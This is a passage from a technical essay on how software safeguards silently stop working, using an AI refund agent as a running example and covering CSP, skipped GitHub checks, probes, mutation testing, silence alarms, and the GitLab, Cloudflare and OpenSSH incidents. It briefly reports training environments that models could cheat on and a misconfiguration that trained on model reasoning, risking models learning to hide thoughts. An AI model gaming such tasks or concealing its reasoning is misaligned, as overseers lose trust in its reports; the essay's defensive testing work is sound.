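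The safeguard with by far the highest failure rate is the Content Security Policy (CSP), a list of rules that a website can send to browsers about which scripts may run on its pages. Its main purpose is to limit cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a hostile script into somebody else's page. In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) searched about 100 billion pages from Google's index and found policies on 1,680,867 hosts. Of the distinct policies meant to restrict scripts, 94.68 percent were ineffective. On 99.34 percent of the hosts, the policy gave no benefit against cross-site scripting.

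Some policies allowed scripts written directly into the page, which is where an attacker's script usually goes. Others allowed scripts from unsafe outside domains. Of the 15 domains that policies most often allowed as sources of scripts, 14 hosted something an attacker could use to bypass the policy.

The 99.34 percent includes sites that never tried to restrict scripts and may have wanted the policy for another purpose, so the 94.68 percent is closer to a rate of failed safeguards. Even that figure includes policies that are weak rather than useless. The hosts shared only 26,011 distinct policies, an average of about 65 hosts per policy, which suggests that many site owners copied a policy without testing it. The study is ten years old and concerns a format that is unusually hard to write correctly, so it is no basis for assuming that 95 percent of simpler safeguards, such as a refund limit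 set by one number, are useless. It does show that a safeguard can be present on more than a million hosts and do almost nothing, because it is easier to verify that a policy exists than that it works.

For AI systems, the closest thing to a misconfiguration rate comes from a review of Anthropic's training environments, the simulated tasks used to train its models. In April 2026 the company froze changes to these environments for about a month and reviewed them. It flagged more than 10 percent of those in use for problems including tasks a model could cheat on, broken tasks and misconfigurations. Anthropic doesn't say what share were misconfigured, and few of these environments are safeguards in the sense used here.

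One of the faults did defeat a safeguard, however. Anthropic tries not to train its models on their own written reasoning, because this might teach them to hide what they are thinking. It found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to train on that reasoning anyway. Anthropic responded by requiring every environment to conform to an agreed specification and pass a new review before returning to use. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. A configuration checker likewise loses much of its value if people get used to dismissing its warnings.

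### Pipeline gates that pass without running

The comparison that checks the register at each build is also a safeguard that a setting can turn off. Many teams would run it on GitHub, a service that stores code and runs automatic jobs on each proposed change. A team can mark a job as required, so nobody can merge a change until the job succeeds.

According to GitHub's documentation, however, a skipped job reports its status as "Success", and it doesn't prevent a merge even if the job is required. Suppose the register comparison once held up an urgent fix, and an engineer gave it a switch:

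```
register_check:
  if: vars.RUN_REGISTER_CHECK == 'true'
```

Months later, somebody clearing out old variables deletes `RUN_REGISTER_CHECK`. The condition is now false, so GitHub skips the job, and every change passes the required check without the check running.

By default, GitHub also skips a job if another job it depends on fails. Teams with many tests often create a final job that depends on all the others and make only that one required. If a test fails, GitHub skips the final job and counts it as a success, so the change can be merged with a failing test.

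GitHub handles skipping differently for a whole workflow, its term for a file of related jobs. If a team sets a workflow to run only when certain files change, and none of them do, the workflow's required checks stay "pending" and block the merge. Engineers who are tired of pending checks sometimes move the condition from the workflow to the job. A skipped job fails open, so the merge can then go ahead without the check having run.

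The usual repair is a final job that always runs, reads the result of every job it depends on, and fails unless each result is exactly "success". This takes a few lines of configuration, but a job that skips for a good reason will now block the change, so the team has to list those reasons in the final job. The comparison should also produce a record when it runs, such as a file with the number of routes it examined. If the release step requires a fresh file for that version of the code, skipping the comparison stops the release, whatever status GitHub displays.

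### Comparing effective configurations

To find safeguards that a setting has turned off, the auditor should check the safety settings that the running programs are using. Each program can report these at start-up and on request, along with the configuration layer each setting came from. Working out the values from the configuration files is less reliable, because the auditor would have to reproduce every rule about which layer overrides the others.

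Suppose the finance team has noticed the missing limit and asked for `REFUND_LIMIT` to be set everywhere, and a technician misses one of eight servers, as happened with the new code at Knight Capital. The reports would look like this:

| Process | Limit in use | Source of the value | Register requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat agent, test server | 200 | Server environment | 200 |
| Chat agent, production servers 1 to 7 | 200 | Server environment | 200 |
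| Chat agent, production server 8 | None | Fallback in the code | 200 |
| Overnight refund job | Not read | None | Exemption, if finance agrees to one |

The last column is essential because comparing environments only with each other would miss a limit that was blank on all the servers. The required value has to come from the short file that people write by hand. The comparison needs a row for each kind of traffic as well as each server. A table with a row for each of Anthropic's routes would have shown classifiers on for the public service and off for the feedback platforms.

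The main drawback of this comparison is noise. Test and production environments differ in hundreds of legitimate ways, and people will soon stop reading a report that lists them all, so the comparison should cover only the settings named in the register. It should also leave out passwords and keys, which effective configurations tend to contain. A reported value shows only what the program is set to use, so a known-bad probe is still needed to test whether the limit blocks a $340 refund.

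### Making the refund limit hard to lose

The shop can prevent most of these faults by giving the limit no default and refusing to start without it:

```
def load_limit():
    limit = float(os.environ["REFUND_LIMIT"])
    if not 0 <= limit <= 1000:
        raise ValueError("REFUND_LIMIT must be 0 to 1000")
    return limit

LIMIT = load_limit()        # runs when the program starts

def check_refund(order, amount):
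    if amount > LIMIT:
        return BLOCK
    ...
```

The square brackets in `load_limit` raise an error if the value is missing, as they do in `reply["score"]` in the fraud check. A blank or a word such as "none" fails to convert to a number. The range check rejects 20,000 and also "nan", which Python accepts as a number, because `amount > LIMIT` is always false when the limit is "nan". Zero now blocks every refund, as the engineer fighting a wave of fraud would expect.

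The drawback is that every developer's laptop and every automated test now needs a value for the limit, and the easiest solution is a sample file that everybody copies. If the sample sets the limit to 999999 so that it doesn't interfere with development or testing, that number will eventually reach production. The upper bound of 1,000 is there partly to prevent that.

Refusing to start can also cause an outage. The damage is small if the shop replaces its servers one at a time and stops at the first failure, because the remaining old servers keep working. But if all the servers restart together after somebody deletes the variable, the whole agent goes down, even though the setting affects only refunds. To avoid this, the program can block only the guarded action by starting the agent without its refund tool, and alert the owner. If a feature-flag service can change the limit while the program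 runs, the program should run the same checks on each new value and keep the last valid one when a check fails.

Blocking and recording need separate switches. If Anthropic's flag had turned off only the blocking, the classifiers would have kept recording what they flagged, and reviewers could have seen the problem in May 2025. With separate switches, the shop's code would still log each refund exempted from the limit, with the amount and whether the limit would have blocked it.

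Storage space is rarely a good reason not to keep such a record. At 100 bytes per verdict, all 133 million of Anthropic's exchanges would have needed about 13 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Keeping the conversations is a harder decision because they contain private information. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, and customers with zero-retention agreements are likely to resist, according to ai.rud.is. A company that deletes transcripts after 30 days could have rescanned only the last month of an eleven-month gap. Verdicts without text raise fewer privacy problems, so the company could keep those for longer.

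Exemptions should have an end date and a defined scope. Suppose finance agrees that the overnight job may refund cancelled orders of any size. The record could be:

```
exempt: refund_limit
applies_to: overnight_job
only_if: refund equals the amount the customer paid
blocking: off
recording: on
approved_by: finance
expires: 2027-03-01
```

The program should enforce each line. The second line would have mattered most at Anthropic, where a flag for internal use took effect on traffic from 50,000 outsiders. If the program had checked who was sending the traffic before applying the flag, the classifiers would have stayed on. The third line allows the refund exemption only while another protection is working, a condition the misconfigured evaluations lacked. An evaluation could likewise run a model with reduced safeguards only after a test connection to the internet has failed.

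After the expiry date, the limit applies to the overnight job again, and a customer who cancels a $900 order has to wait for somebody to approve the refund. Warning the finance team two weeks earlier should usually prevent that. If flags had expired after 90 days, Anthropic's would have come up for renewal three times during the eleven months. Somebody might have renewed it each time without looking, but they would at least have had a question on the renewal form about what traffic it applied to. Once nobody needs an exemption, the team should delete the flag, not just turn it off, because a flag left in the code can come back on, as Knight's did.

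## Testing that a safeguard still works, and how often

Every server can report a limit of $200 while the shop pays refunds of any size. Suppose an engineer makes `check_refund` asynchronous, so that the agent can do other work while it waits for the fraud service, and rewrites `issue_refund` at the same time:

```
async def check_refund(order, amount):
    ...

def issue_refund(order, amount):
    if check_refund(order, amount) == BLOCK:
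        return
    payments.refund(order, amount)
```

In Python, calling an asynchronous function without the keyword `await` doesn't run it. The call returns a placeholder object instead of a verdict. The placeholder never equals BLOCK, so the shop pays every refund. (The original comparison, `== ALLOW`, would have stopped every refund, and somebody would have noticed.)

None of the inspections so far would find the missing `await`. The call graph still shows `issue_refund` calling `check_refund`, the fraud service is running, and the limit has the right value. The unit tests pass because they call `check_refund` with `await`. Python does log a warning, but it may go unread. One request for a $340 refund would expose the fault immediately, because blocking it requires all four conditions for a live safeguard to hold.

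### Known-bad probes

A known-bad probe is a request that a safeguard should catch, sent on purpose to test it. The most familiar example is the EICAR test file for antivirus software. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing with a real virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works. The test file is a harmless program, 68 ordinary characters long, that prints a short message. Antivirus makers agreed that their products would react to it as if it were a virus. Before that, most had their own test files, which other companies' products did not detect.

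EICAR also offers its test file in a zip archive and in a nested archive, to show how many layers a scanner checks. A team building an AI agent can similarly send the same forbidden refund request through the chat window, the email channel and a sub-agent.

AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2018) describes the EICAR test file as a way to check that security software is installed and active. The file can't show how good a scanner is, because a scanner that recognised its 68 characters and no actual virus would pass. Products also recognise the file by different rules. Abrams (1999) reported that most scanners ignored the string if other characters came before it, while one needed only the first 30 characters.

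AI providers have occasionally published something comparable. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave developers a string that made the service return a refusal, so they could test how their product handled refusals without writing a prompt that broke the rules. By May 2026, the page was called *Streaming refusals* and no longer included the string. According to Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, the string no longer worked by then either.

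If a test sent the string and required a refusal, it would have started to fail, and somebody would have looked into it. But a test that sent the string and checked only that the product didn't crash would have kept passing, even though the model was now sending ordinary answers and the refusal code no longer ran.

The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so a monitor that counts errors won't detect it. The response also names the policy category behind the refusal, so a probe can confirm that the right safeguard acted. If developers set the service to retry a refused request on another model, the final text may not show that the first model refused.

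### A probe for the refund agent

A probe must be harmless even if the safeguard is broken, since it is meant to find broken safeguards. The shop can place three orders on its own payment cards, so that a refund paid by mistake comes back to the shop.

```
PROBES = [
    # order             amount   paid?   reason in log
    ("control-order",        1,  True,   None),
    ("large-order",        201,  False,  "over limit"),
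    ("flagged-order",       50,  False,  "fraud score"),
]

def run_probes(server):
    for order, amount, should_pay, reason in PROBES:
        request = server.execute(refund_call(order, amount))
        wait(60)                                   # seconds
        paid = provider.has_refund(request.id)
        logged = verdict_log.reason(request.id)
        if paid != should_pay or logged != reason:
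            alert_owner(server, order, amount)
    report_finished("refund probes", server)
```

The probe sends its request directly to `execute`, the function that receives the model's tool calls. A request typed into the chat window might never reach `execute`, because the model has instructions not to refund more than $200 and would probably refuse. A tester could then mistake the model's refusal for a working check.

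The shop should pay the first refund, which is a control like the ordinary customer's refund in the staging drill. As a related precaution, guardscope requires a refusal before it starts measuring.

The second amount is $201 because a $340 probe would not detect that the limit had risen to $300. If finance changes the limit, the probe's amount should follow the required value in the safeguard register. If it followed the value the program is using, the probe would change along with a wrong limit and fail to detect it.

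The program looks for the refund in the payment provider's records, so it would catch a check that logs "over limit" but still lets the refund through. Comparing the reasons, as in the drill, catches a refund that was correctly stopped but for the wrong reason, such as a $50 refund stopped by a limit that somebody set to $20.

Some actions are too dangerous to attempt on the real target. To test the rule against wiping a production database, a team can create an empty database covered by the same rule and try to wipe it. The rule must not mention the empty database by name, because then the test could pass even if the production database were unprotected.

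A filter for dangerous questions is harder to test, because a realistic test question may itself be something the company doesn't want in its systems. One solution, borrowed from antivirus makers, is to have the filter block an agreed nonsense phrase. This shows that the filter runs and that the product acts on its result, but not that the filter recognises dangerous material. The company should test that separately in an isolated environment, as EICAR recommends for real viruses.

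### How probes go wrong

A safeguard can pass a probe only because it has been set to catch that particular input. The nonsense phrase works this way by design, but it can also happen by accident. For instance, if the fraud team adds the flagged test card to a list of blocked cards, the probe will pass even if the fraud model has stopped working. The shop can reduce this risk by using several test customers and replacing them now and then.

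Probes often miss the route that real requests take. Test accounts may have special permissions, and an internal network address may switch on an internal setting. During the eleven months when Anthropic's classifiers were off on its feedback platforms, a daily probe through the public service would have passed every time. The shop therefore needs to run its probes on each server and at each entry point that can pay a refund.

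Probes also distort records. A refund limit that blocks one real request a month will appear to block one a day if the log includes a daily probe. An alarm for missing blocks would then fail to go off even if customers' refunds were bypassing the check. The shop should keep a separate list of probe IDs and exclude those probes when it counts blocks. It shouldn't mark the requests themselves, because any code on the route could read the mark and handle probes differently from real requests.

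The refund probes cost very little money. The two blocked orders can be reused as long as the safeguards work, and a $365 control order, refunded a dollar at a time, lasts one server a year. Staff time is the larger burden, especially if a slow payment provider keeps causing false alarms. Each probe of a safeguard that relies on human approval takes up a reviewer's time, so a team might send these probes monthly. It should tell the reviewers that some requests are tests.

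### Mutation tests

A probe tests the running product, but the shop would rather find a lost check before release. Its automated tests can catch the loss only if at least one of them fails when the check is missing. The shop can use mutation testing to find out whether one does. This means deliberately breaking the code and then running the tests. The tests "kill" the altered program, called a mutant, if any of them fails, and it "survives" if they all pass.

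Code coverage, which records the lines that ran during the tests, is a weaker measure. A test can run every line of `check_refund` without checking what happens to the money. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale*, by Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), gives a similar example, in which tests run a function that fills a buffer but never check its contents, so they still pass if the line that fills it is deleted.

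For the refund agent, the mutation test could look like this:

```
MUTANTS = [
    # original line, replacement, tests that must now fail
    ("if amount > LIMIT:", "if False:", {"large_refund"}),
    ("if score > 0.8:", "if False:", {"flagged_customer"}),
    ("if check_refund(order, amount) == ALLOW:", "if True:",
        {"large_refund", "flagged_customer"}),
]

def test_that_safeguards_matter():
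    assert failing_tests("refunds.py") == set()
    for old, new, expected in MUTANTS:
        mutant = replace_once("refunds.py", old, new)
        assert failing_tests(mutant) == expected
```

`failing_tests` runs the shop's end-to-end tests, which send refunds through the executor to a simulated payment provider. It must run only these tests, because a unit test that calls `check_refund` directly would kill the first two mutants even if no refund in production went through the check.

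The mutation test specifies which tests should fail because a mutant can also be killed for the wrong reason. Petrović and colleagues found that deleting code from a Go program usually stops it from compiling. Every test then fails, so the mutant appears to have been killed. `replace_once` raises an error if the original line is missing or appears twice, so whoever refactors the function has to update the list.

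In mutation testing, an equivalent mutant is a changed version of a program that behaves exactly like the original, so no test can tell the two apart. If deleting a safeguard produces an equivalent mutant, the safeguard was doing nothing. That makes these mutants useful for finding vestigial safeguards, although most users of mutation testing treat them as noise.

### Mutation testing at Google

Google has the largest published use of mutation testing. Its system creates mutants when a developer submits a code change for review, and shows the developer and reviewers some of those that the existing tests miss. Petrović and colleagues analysed 16.9 million mutants from 776,740 changes and found that 12.5 percent survived the tests.

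At first, developers thought only 15 percent of the mutants they were shown were worth acting on. Google raised this to 89 percent, mainly by no longer mutating code that developers didn't want to test. These filters and a limit of one mutant per line cut the median number of mutants per code change from 820 to seven.

The filters exclude much of the code that makes up safeguards. The system skips logging, monitoring counters, assertions, configuration flags and the switches for gradual rollouts. This makes sense for ordinary code, but an audit log is a safeguard, and a flag can turn a safeguard off. The system also mutates only lines that a developer has just changed and that a test already covers, so it never mutates an old refund check that nobody edits or a new one that has no tests. A team that adopts a general mutation tool should still write a short list of mutants by hand for the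 safeguards in its register.

There is good evidence that surviving mutants point to real faults. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), by the same researchers, examined 1,502 high-priority bugs at Google. For 70 percent of them, mutation testing of the faulty code would have reported a surviving mutant that the tests written for the fix killed. The existing tests already covered the faulty code, so coverage would have given no warning.

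The researchers examined 50 of the remaining bugs. For 23, no obvious mutation would have helped, and some involved subtle changes to configuration. For another 14, the tool's mutations were too weak, partly because it doesn't delete `return` statements. The line that blocks a refund in `check_refund` is a `return` statement, so the tool wouldn't delete it.

Developers don't always act on the mutants reported to them. *Please fix this mutant* (Fraser, Ivanković and Just, 2023), a later study of 633 code changes at Google, found that developers resolved 38 percent of the mutants they saw and 60 percent of the productive ones. For the few mutants that remove a safeguard, the build should fail until a test kills them.

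### Mutating an agent's permissions

An agent's safeguards are often written as a list of which agent may use which tool. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, altered such lists in ten workflows built with OpenAI's agent toolkit. In one, an airline's customer-service workflow, an agent that answers common questions must not change seat bookings. The researchers made 1,084 mutants (altered versions of the workflows), for example by allowing a forbidden tool or removing a handover between agents. They ran each relevant test three times and took the majority result, because language models can behave differently from run to run.

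Three of the test suites imitated common practice: a developer's quick checks, a random sample, and tests of whether the agents complete their tasks. These suites detected only 40 to 56 percent of the mutants that could lead an agent to make a forbidden tool call. They detected 19 to 28 percent of the detectable mutants that deleted a restriction without granting the tool. An agent with a permission it shouldn't have can still do its normal job, and it seldom tries the forbidden action unprompted.

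A fourth suite, which included a request for every forbidden combination of agent and tool, caught all the detectable mutants. This follows from the study's method, because the researchers counted a mutant as detectable only if one of this suite's requests exposed it. The figures for the other three suites are therefore more informative, though they come from one toolkit and one older model, gpt-4.1-mini, and simple rules generated the suites. Still, the study suggests a simple practice, which is to write a test that attempts each action an agent's permissions forbid.

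Language models can now write many of these tests. Meta's ACH system takes a written description of a concern and has a model write faults that would cause it, then tests that catch those faults. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025) applied ACH to privacy faults in 10,795 classes (units of program code) and obtained 571 new tests. Of these, 277 covered no additional lines, so a team that judged tests by coverage would have discarded them.

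Engineers accepted 73 percent of the ACH tests they reviewed but judged only 36 percent relevant to privacy. ACH used a model from 2024, and a current one would probably do better. A team could describe its concern as "a refund reaches the payment provider without a valid check", but someone would still have to pick the tests that address it.

### Alarms for silence

An activity alarm fires when a safeguard has been silent for longer than its usual rate of blocking would explain.

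If a working safeguard blocks a share p of requests, independently of one another, the chance that it blocks none of the next n is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≈ e<sup>−pn</sup>

If a working safeguard normally blocks one request in 10,000, the chance that it blocks none of 30,000 requests is about 5 percent (pn is 3). For 46,000 requests, the chance is about 1 percent. The time needed to see that many requests depends on traffic. The last column of this table uses the shop's 200 refunds a day.

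| Requests normally blocked | Silence with a 5% chance | Silence with a 1% chance | Time to reach the 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 requests | 460 requests | 2.3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 requests | 46,000 requests | 230 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million requests | 4.6 million requests | 63 years |

The shop's fraud check normally blocks two refunds a day, as in the first row, so the alarm would detect within three days that the fraud service had been retired. The alarm would take most of a year to detect that a safeguard in the second row had stopped working.

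These percentages are easy to misread. A 5 percent chance of silence from a working safeguard doesn't mean a 95 percent chance that the safeguard is broken. Suppose that at any given time there is a 1 percent chance that it is broken, and that a broken one never blocks anything. After 30,000 silent requests, the chance that it is broken is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

After 46,000, it is about 50 percent. When the alarm goes off, it makes sense to send a probe, which settles the question in a minute.

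An alarm that runs continuously will also sometimes go off while the safeguard is working. With p at one in 10,000, a working safeguard will stay silent for 46,000 requests in a row about once in every 990,000 requests. The shop would get a false alarm about once in more than 13 years, but a service with 400,000 requests a day would get one every two or three days. Such a service can raise the threshold to about 96,000 requests to reduce false alarms to about one a year and still detect a dead safeguard within six hours.

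The calculation fails in several situations. Safeguards against very rare actions may never get enough traffic, as the last row of the table shows. Fraud tends to come in waves, so a working check can go much longer without triggering than the formula predicts, and the longest gap in the past year may be a better guide. Traffic can also change. If the shop switches to a model that follows its instructions more reliably, the agent will attempt fewer large refunds and the limit will have less to block.

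A partial failure may not trigger the alarm. In the half-migrated shop, blocked email refunds would stop the alarm from going off even though the chat window had no limit, so the alarm should count each entry point separately. It should also count requests at the payment system, because a count kept in `check_refund` would fall to zero if the check were bypassed, and the alarm would never reach its threshold.

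### How often to test

For safeguards that rarely block anything, the shop has to rely on probes and decide how often to send them. Reliability engineers had already worked this out for machines. In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines called a failure hidden if the crew would not notice it during normal duties, and they prescribed scheduled inspections to find such failures. A failed fire detector does no harm until there is a fire, so the inspection has to find the failure before then. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, calls such an inspection a proof test.

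Suppose a safeguard fails at a constant average rate λ, and that the shop tests it at regular intervals of length T and repairs it immediately if it has failed. At a time t after a test, the chance that it has already failed is 1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>. Averaging this from one test to the next gives the share of time for which the action is unprotected:

U = (1/T) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> (1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>) dt = 1 − (1 − e<sup>−λT</sup>)/(λT)

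When λT is small, U is roughly λT/2, because a failure happens on average about halfway between two tests and so lasts for about half an interval.

The next table assumes one failure a year. Its last column uses the shop's fraud check, which saves $160 a day when it works.

| Time between tests | Share of time unprotected | Days a year | Bad refunds a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.14% | 0.5 | $80 |
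| 1 week | 0.95% | 3.5 | $560 |
| 1 month | 4% | 15 | $2,400 |
| 330 days | 34% | 125 | $20,000 |

The interval in the last row is about as long as the period when Anthropic's classifiers were off. The shortcut λT/2 gives 45 percent for that row instead of 34, so it is only suitable for short intervals.

The failure rate is the weakest part of the calculation. IEC 61508 uses this arithmetic for hardware that wears out or breaks at random, but it treats software faults as systematic, because code doesn't wear out and a fault remains until somebody changes something. For `check_refund`, λ is the rate at which people break it, and one failure a year is only an assumption. If the true rate is four a year, daily tests leave the action unprotected 0.55 percent of the time, which may still be acceptable, but monthly tests leave it unprotected about 15 percent of the time.

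The formula also assumes that the test detects every failure. Suppose the daily probe misses one failure in ten, perhaps because it doesn't cover the overnight job, and an annual audit finds the rest. The unprotected share rises from 0.14 percent to about 5 percent, which is worse than it would be with a perfect test run once a month. A team that tests daily should therefore extend the test to the routes it misses before running it hourly.

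Repairs also take time. If the safeguard fails once a year, each day spent on a repair adds about 0.27 percentage points to the share of time the refund tool runs without a working safeguard. That is twice what the average wait for the next daily test adds. The shop can avoid most of the risk during repairs by turning off the refund tool as soon as a probe fails.

Finally, failures don't occur at a constant rate. The executor, the missing variable and the forgotten `await` all took effect when somebody deployed a change. So the shop should run the probes on each server after every deployment, and also after every change to a setting or feature flag. These probes would find failures caused by such changes within minutes. If those make up nine in ten failures, weekly tests for the rest would leave refunds unprotected only about 0.1 percent of the time, less than with daily tests alone.

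The scheduled probes are still necessary because a safeguard can fail even when the shop has changed nothing. Another team may retire a service, a password may expire, or a model provider may change a default.

### GitLab's missing backups

A test is useless if nobody receives its result. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how the software company learned this. An engineer trying to repair a standby copy of the company's main database meant to empty the copy's data directory, but ran the command on the main database server by mistake. The engineer stopped the command after a second or two, but it had already deleted about 300 gigabytes.

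GitLab was supposed to have a backup from the previous 24 hours in Amazon's online storage, but the storage was empty. The backup job used a program from version 9.2 of the database software, while the database ran version 9.6, and the program stopped with an error whenever the versions didn't match. The software package normally selected the right version based on the database's files, but the job ran on a server without those files, so the package defaulted to 9.2.

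Each failed backup produced an email, but the receiving server rejected these emails because they lacked the authentication that GitLab's mail system required. GitLab's staff saw no warnings, so they believed the backups worked. The company had also left disk snapshots, another kind of backup, turned off for its database servers because it assumed its other procedures were sufficient. Nobody tested whether the company could restore its data, because nobody was responsible for doing so.

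GitLab recovered most of the database by luck. About six hours before the accident, an engineer had copied it to a test environment for unrelated work. Copying it back took around 18 hours. The company permanently lost the changes made since that copy. The loss affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

A backup doesn't block anything, but like a safeguard, it can stop working without anyone noticing until they need it. GitLab's backup alerts reported only failures, a common design fault in monitoring, so a broken alert looked the same as a good backup. When GitLab published its postmortem ten days later, it still had to automate tests of restoring the database and assign an owner for the data. It had already built a public page about its backups, which showed that day that the newest one was three days old.

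The refund probe should also report success. Its last line, `report_finished`, sends a message after each run, and a separate monitor alerts the owner if no message arrives for 26 hours. The monitor should run outside the shop's servers and send alerts through a different channel, or one fault could disable both the probe and the monitor.

The shop should also test that alerts reach the owner. Once a month, it can add a probe with a deliberately wrong expectation, for example that the $1 control refund should be blocked. The comparison fails, `alert_owner` runs, and the owner has an hour to confirm receipt. If no confirmation arrives, somebody should find out whether the alert went to a mailbox that rejected it, a muted channel or a person who has left the company.

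## Refactoring without losing safeguards

Probes and alarms detect a safeguard's failure after it happens. It takes less effort to keep the safeguard working during refactoring, which is when the refund agent lost most of its checks.

### What reviewers could see at Cloudflare and OpenSSH

In July 2019, Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for websites, failed worldwide for 27 minutes. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) traces the outage to a new firewall rule containing a text-matching pattern that could take an enormous number of steps. The pattern exhausted the processors that handled web traffic.

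The firewall used to have a protection against excessive processor use that would have helped. Cloudflare's engineers had removed it by mistake a few weeks earlier, while refactoring the firewall to use less processor time.

A reviewer of that refactoring could presumably have seen the deleted lines, but no test would have revealed the deletion. Cloudflare's tests sent the firewall a huge collection of requests to check that it blocked attacks and let ordinary traffic through, but they didn't measure processor use. A limit on runaway patterns also has no effect until a pattern uses too much processor time, so the refactored firewall would have looked at least as good as the old one.

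The dangerous rule later passed the same tests, and according to the logs it didn't make them run longer, so timing the test suite would not have exposed the missing protection. The suite needed a known-bad probe for this safeguard, meaning a test that runs a deliberately runaway pattern and passes only if the firewall stops it.

Cloudflare released its other software first to a location that only employees used, then to small groups of customers. Firewall rules skipped those stages because the team had to respond quickly to new attacks. The team had handled 476 change requests in 60 days, about one every three hours, and each new rule reached every server within seconds. The rule that caused the outage was in observe-only mode, but servers still had to run it.

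Cloudflare restored the protection, inspected all 3,868 of its managed firewall rules, and planned a move to a matching engine with guaranteed limits on running time. That move is the most durable of the three repairs because the limit would be built into the engine, not kept in separate code that someone could remove during a cleanup.

OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote servers, went without a safeguard for much longer. Its developers fixed a security flaw in 2006 by making an unsafe function safe. A change in October 2020 accidentally undid the fix, according to *The regreSSHion Bug* by Qualys, the security company that found the fault. Every portable version from 8.5p1 to 9.7p1 shipped without the fix, and OpenSSH's *release 9.8* restored it in July 2024.

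The change had dropped two lines, an `#ifdef` condition around the function's logging code. On some systems, writing to a log is unsafe at the point where the program calls this function, and the condition made the compiler leave the logging code out on those systems. OpenSSH's *Announce*, a message with a minimal patch, puts the condition back around the function's body. Because the safeguard worked by keeping code out, removing it left no unused function for a dead-code tool to find.

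Miller (2025), an OpenSSH maintainer, takes responsibility for the mistake in *Inquiry about regreSSHion postmortem*. OpenSSH's developers make changes for the operating system OpenBSD and then merge them into a portable version for Linux and other systems. Miller was merging an improvement to the logging code and lost the two lines in a diff (a list of changed lines) about 500 lines long. The project reviews essentially all non-trivial changes before anyone commits them, but nobody reviews them again after the merge.

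The two lines existed only in the portable version, so the reviewer of the original change could not have noticed their removal. Nobody was assigned to compare the portable version before and after the merge. A script could do most of that comparison by listing every portable-only line that a merge deletes.

OpenSSH confines part of the program in a sandbox, and in May 2021 a bug report showed the function causing violations of the sandbox's rules. In *CVE-2024-6387* (2024), the pseudonymous security researcher Solar Designer quotes Miller wondering "why this is triggering when it wasn't before". Miller changed the code so that the sandboxed part no longer called the function. This stopped the violations, but the two lines stayed missing for three more years. Qualys later confirmed that the violations and the flaw had the same cause. If a safeguard starts reporting problems after a refactoring,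 the team should find out what changed before making the reports stop.

Miller (2025), in *Followup on Inquiry about regreSSHion postmortem*, defends the process, noting that it has produced one such merge error in more than 25 years and many thousands of changes. That counts only known errors, but is still a good record for people working at human speed. A team whose coding agents merge 40 changes a day merges about 14,600 a year. If one in 10,000 lost a safeguard, the team would lose one about every eight months.

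### Architecture erosion and refactoring faults

Neither case involved an obviously reckless change, which fits the findings of research on architecture erosion. *Understanding Software Architecture Erosion* reviewed 73 papers published from 2006 to 2019. Thirty of them define erosion as code that violates the intended design, nine as a decaying structure, six as falling quality and three as growing resistance to change. A few combine these definitions.

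The review distinguishes two kinds of violation, and the shop's new executor introduced both. It added a link that was not in the design, from the executor to the payment client, and dropped one that the design required, from the refund tool to the check. A team needs to look for both kinds, because a rule against unplanned links will not detect a missing one.

Of the 73 papers, 47 give reasons for erosion, and the review sorts these reasons into 13 groups. They include deadline pressure, missing documentation and developers leaving. The review also notes that seemingly harmless bug fixes and refactoring can have effects throughout a system, and it describes an "incubation period" during which a program with a damaged structure still performs well. One paper suggests that erosion may be worse in dynamic languages, where a program can choose which function to call as it runs and fewer tools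 exist to check the structure. Most agent harnesses written in Python would fit that description.

Practitioners give a similar account. *Understanding Architecture Erosion* analysed 80 online posts and the answers of 13 software professionals. Inappropriate architectural changes were the cause mentioned most often, 22 times, while lost knowledge was mentioned nine times. The professionals knew of no tool made specifically for detecting erosion and used general tools that show its symptoms. One thought code review was enough to prevent erosion in a small team. The researchers found these people through their posts about erosion, so the counts reflect what developers worried about erosion discuss, not how often each cause occurs.

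Code review does work fairly well once a reviewer has noticed something. Li, Soliman and colleagues (2022), in *Symptoms of Architecture Erosion in Code Reviews*, studied reviews from 2014 to 2018 in the two most active projects of OpenStack, an open-source system for running cloud servers. They found 472 discussions of erosion symptoms:

| Symptom | Discussions |
|---|---|
| Code that breaks a design rule | 75 |
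| The same function written twice | 73 |
| Components that depend on each other in a circle | 56 |
| Obsolete functions | 39 |
| Other symptoms | 229 |

Li and colleagues report that developers addressed 423 of the 472 symptoms, or 89.6 percent. But that count includes 111 symptoms in changes that the developers abandoned, often because the change failed its automated tests. In the 361 changes that they merged, developers fixed the symptom in 312 and ignored it in 49, or about one in seven.

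The study can't show how many problems reviewers missed, and its keyword search probably overlooked many of the discussions they did have. In a random sample of 1,063 comments without the keywords, seven were about erosion. If that share held for all 289,100 such comments, there would be about 1,900 more on top of the 502 in the study, though with only seven cases in the sample, the true number could easily be half or double that. Even with 1,900 more, fewer than one review comment in 100 would concern erosion, so a team shouldn't rely on reviewers to raise it unprompted.

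If one of the obsolete functions is a safeguard, the reviewer should ask whether to reconnect it before asking the author to delete it.

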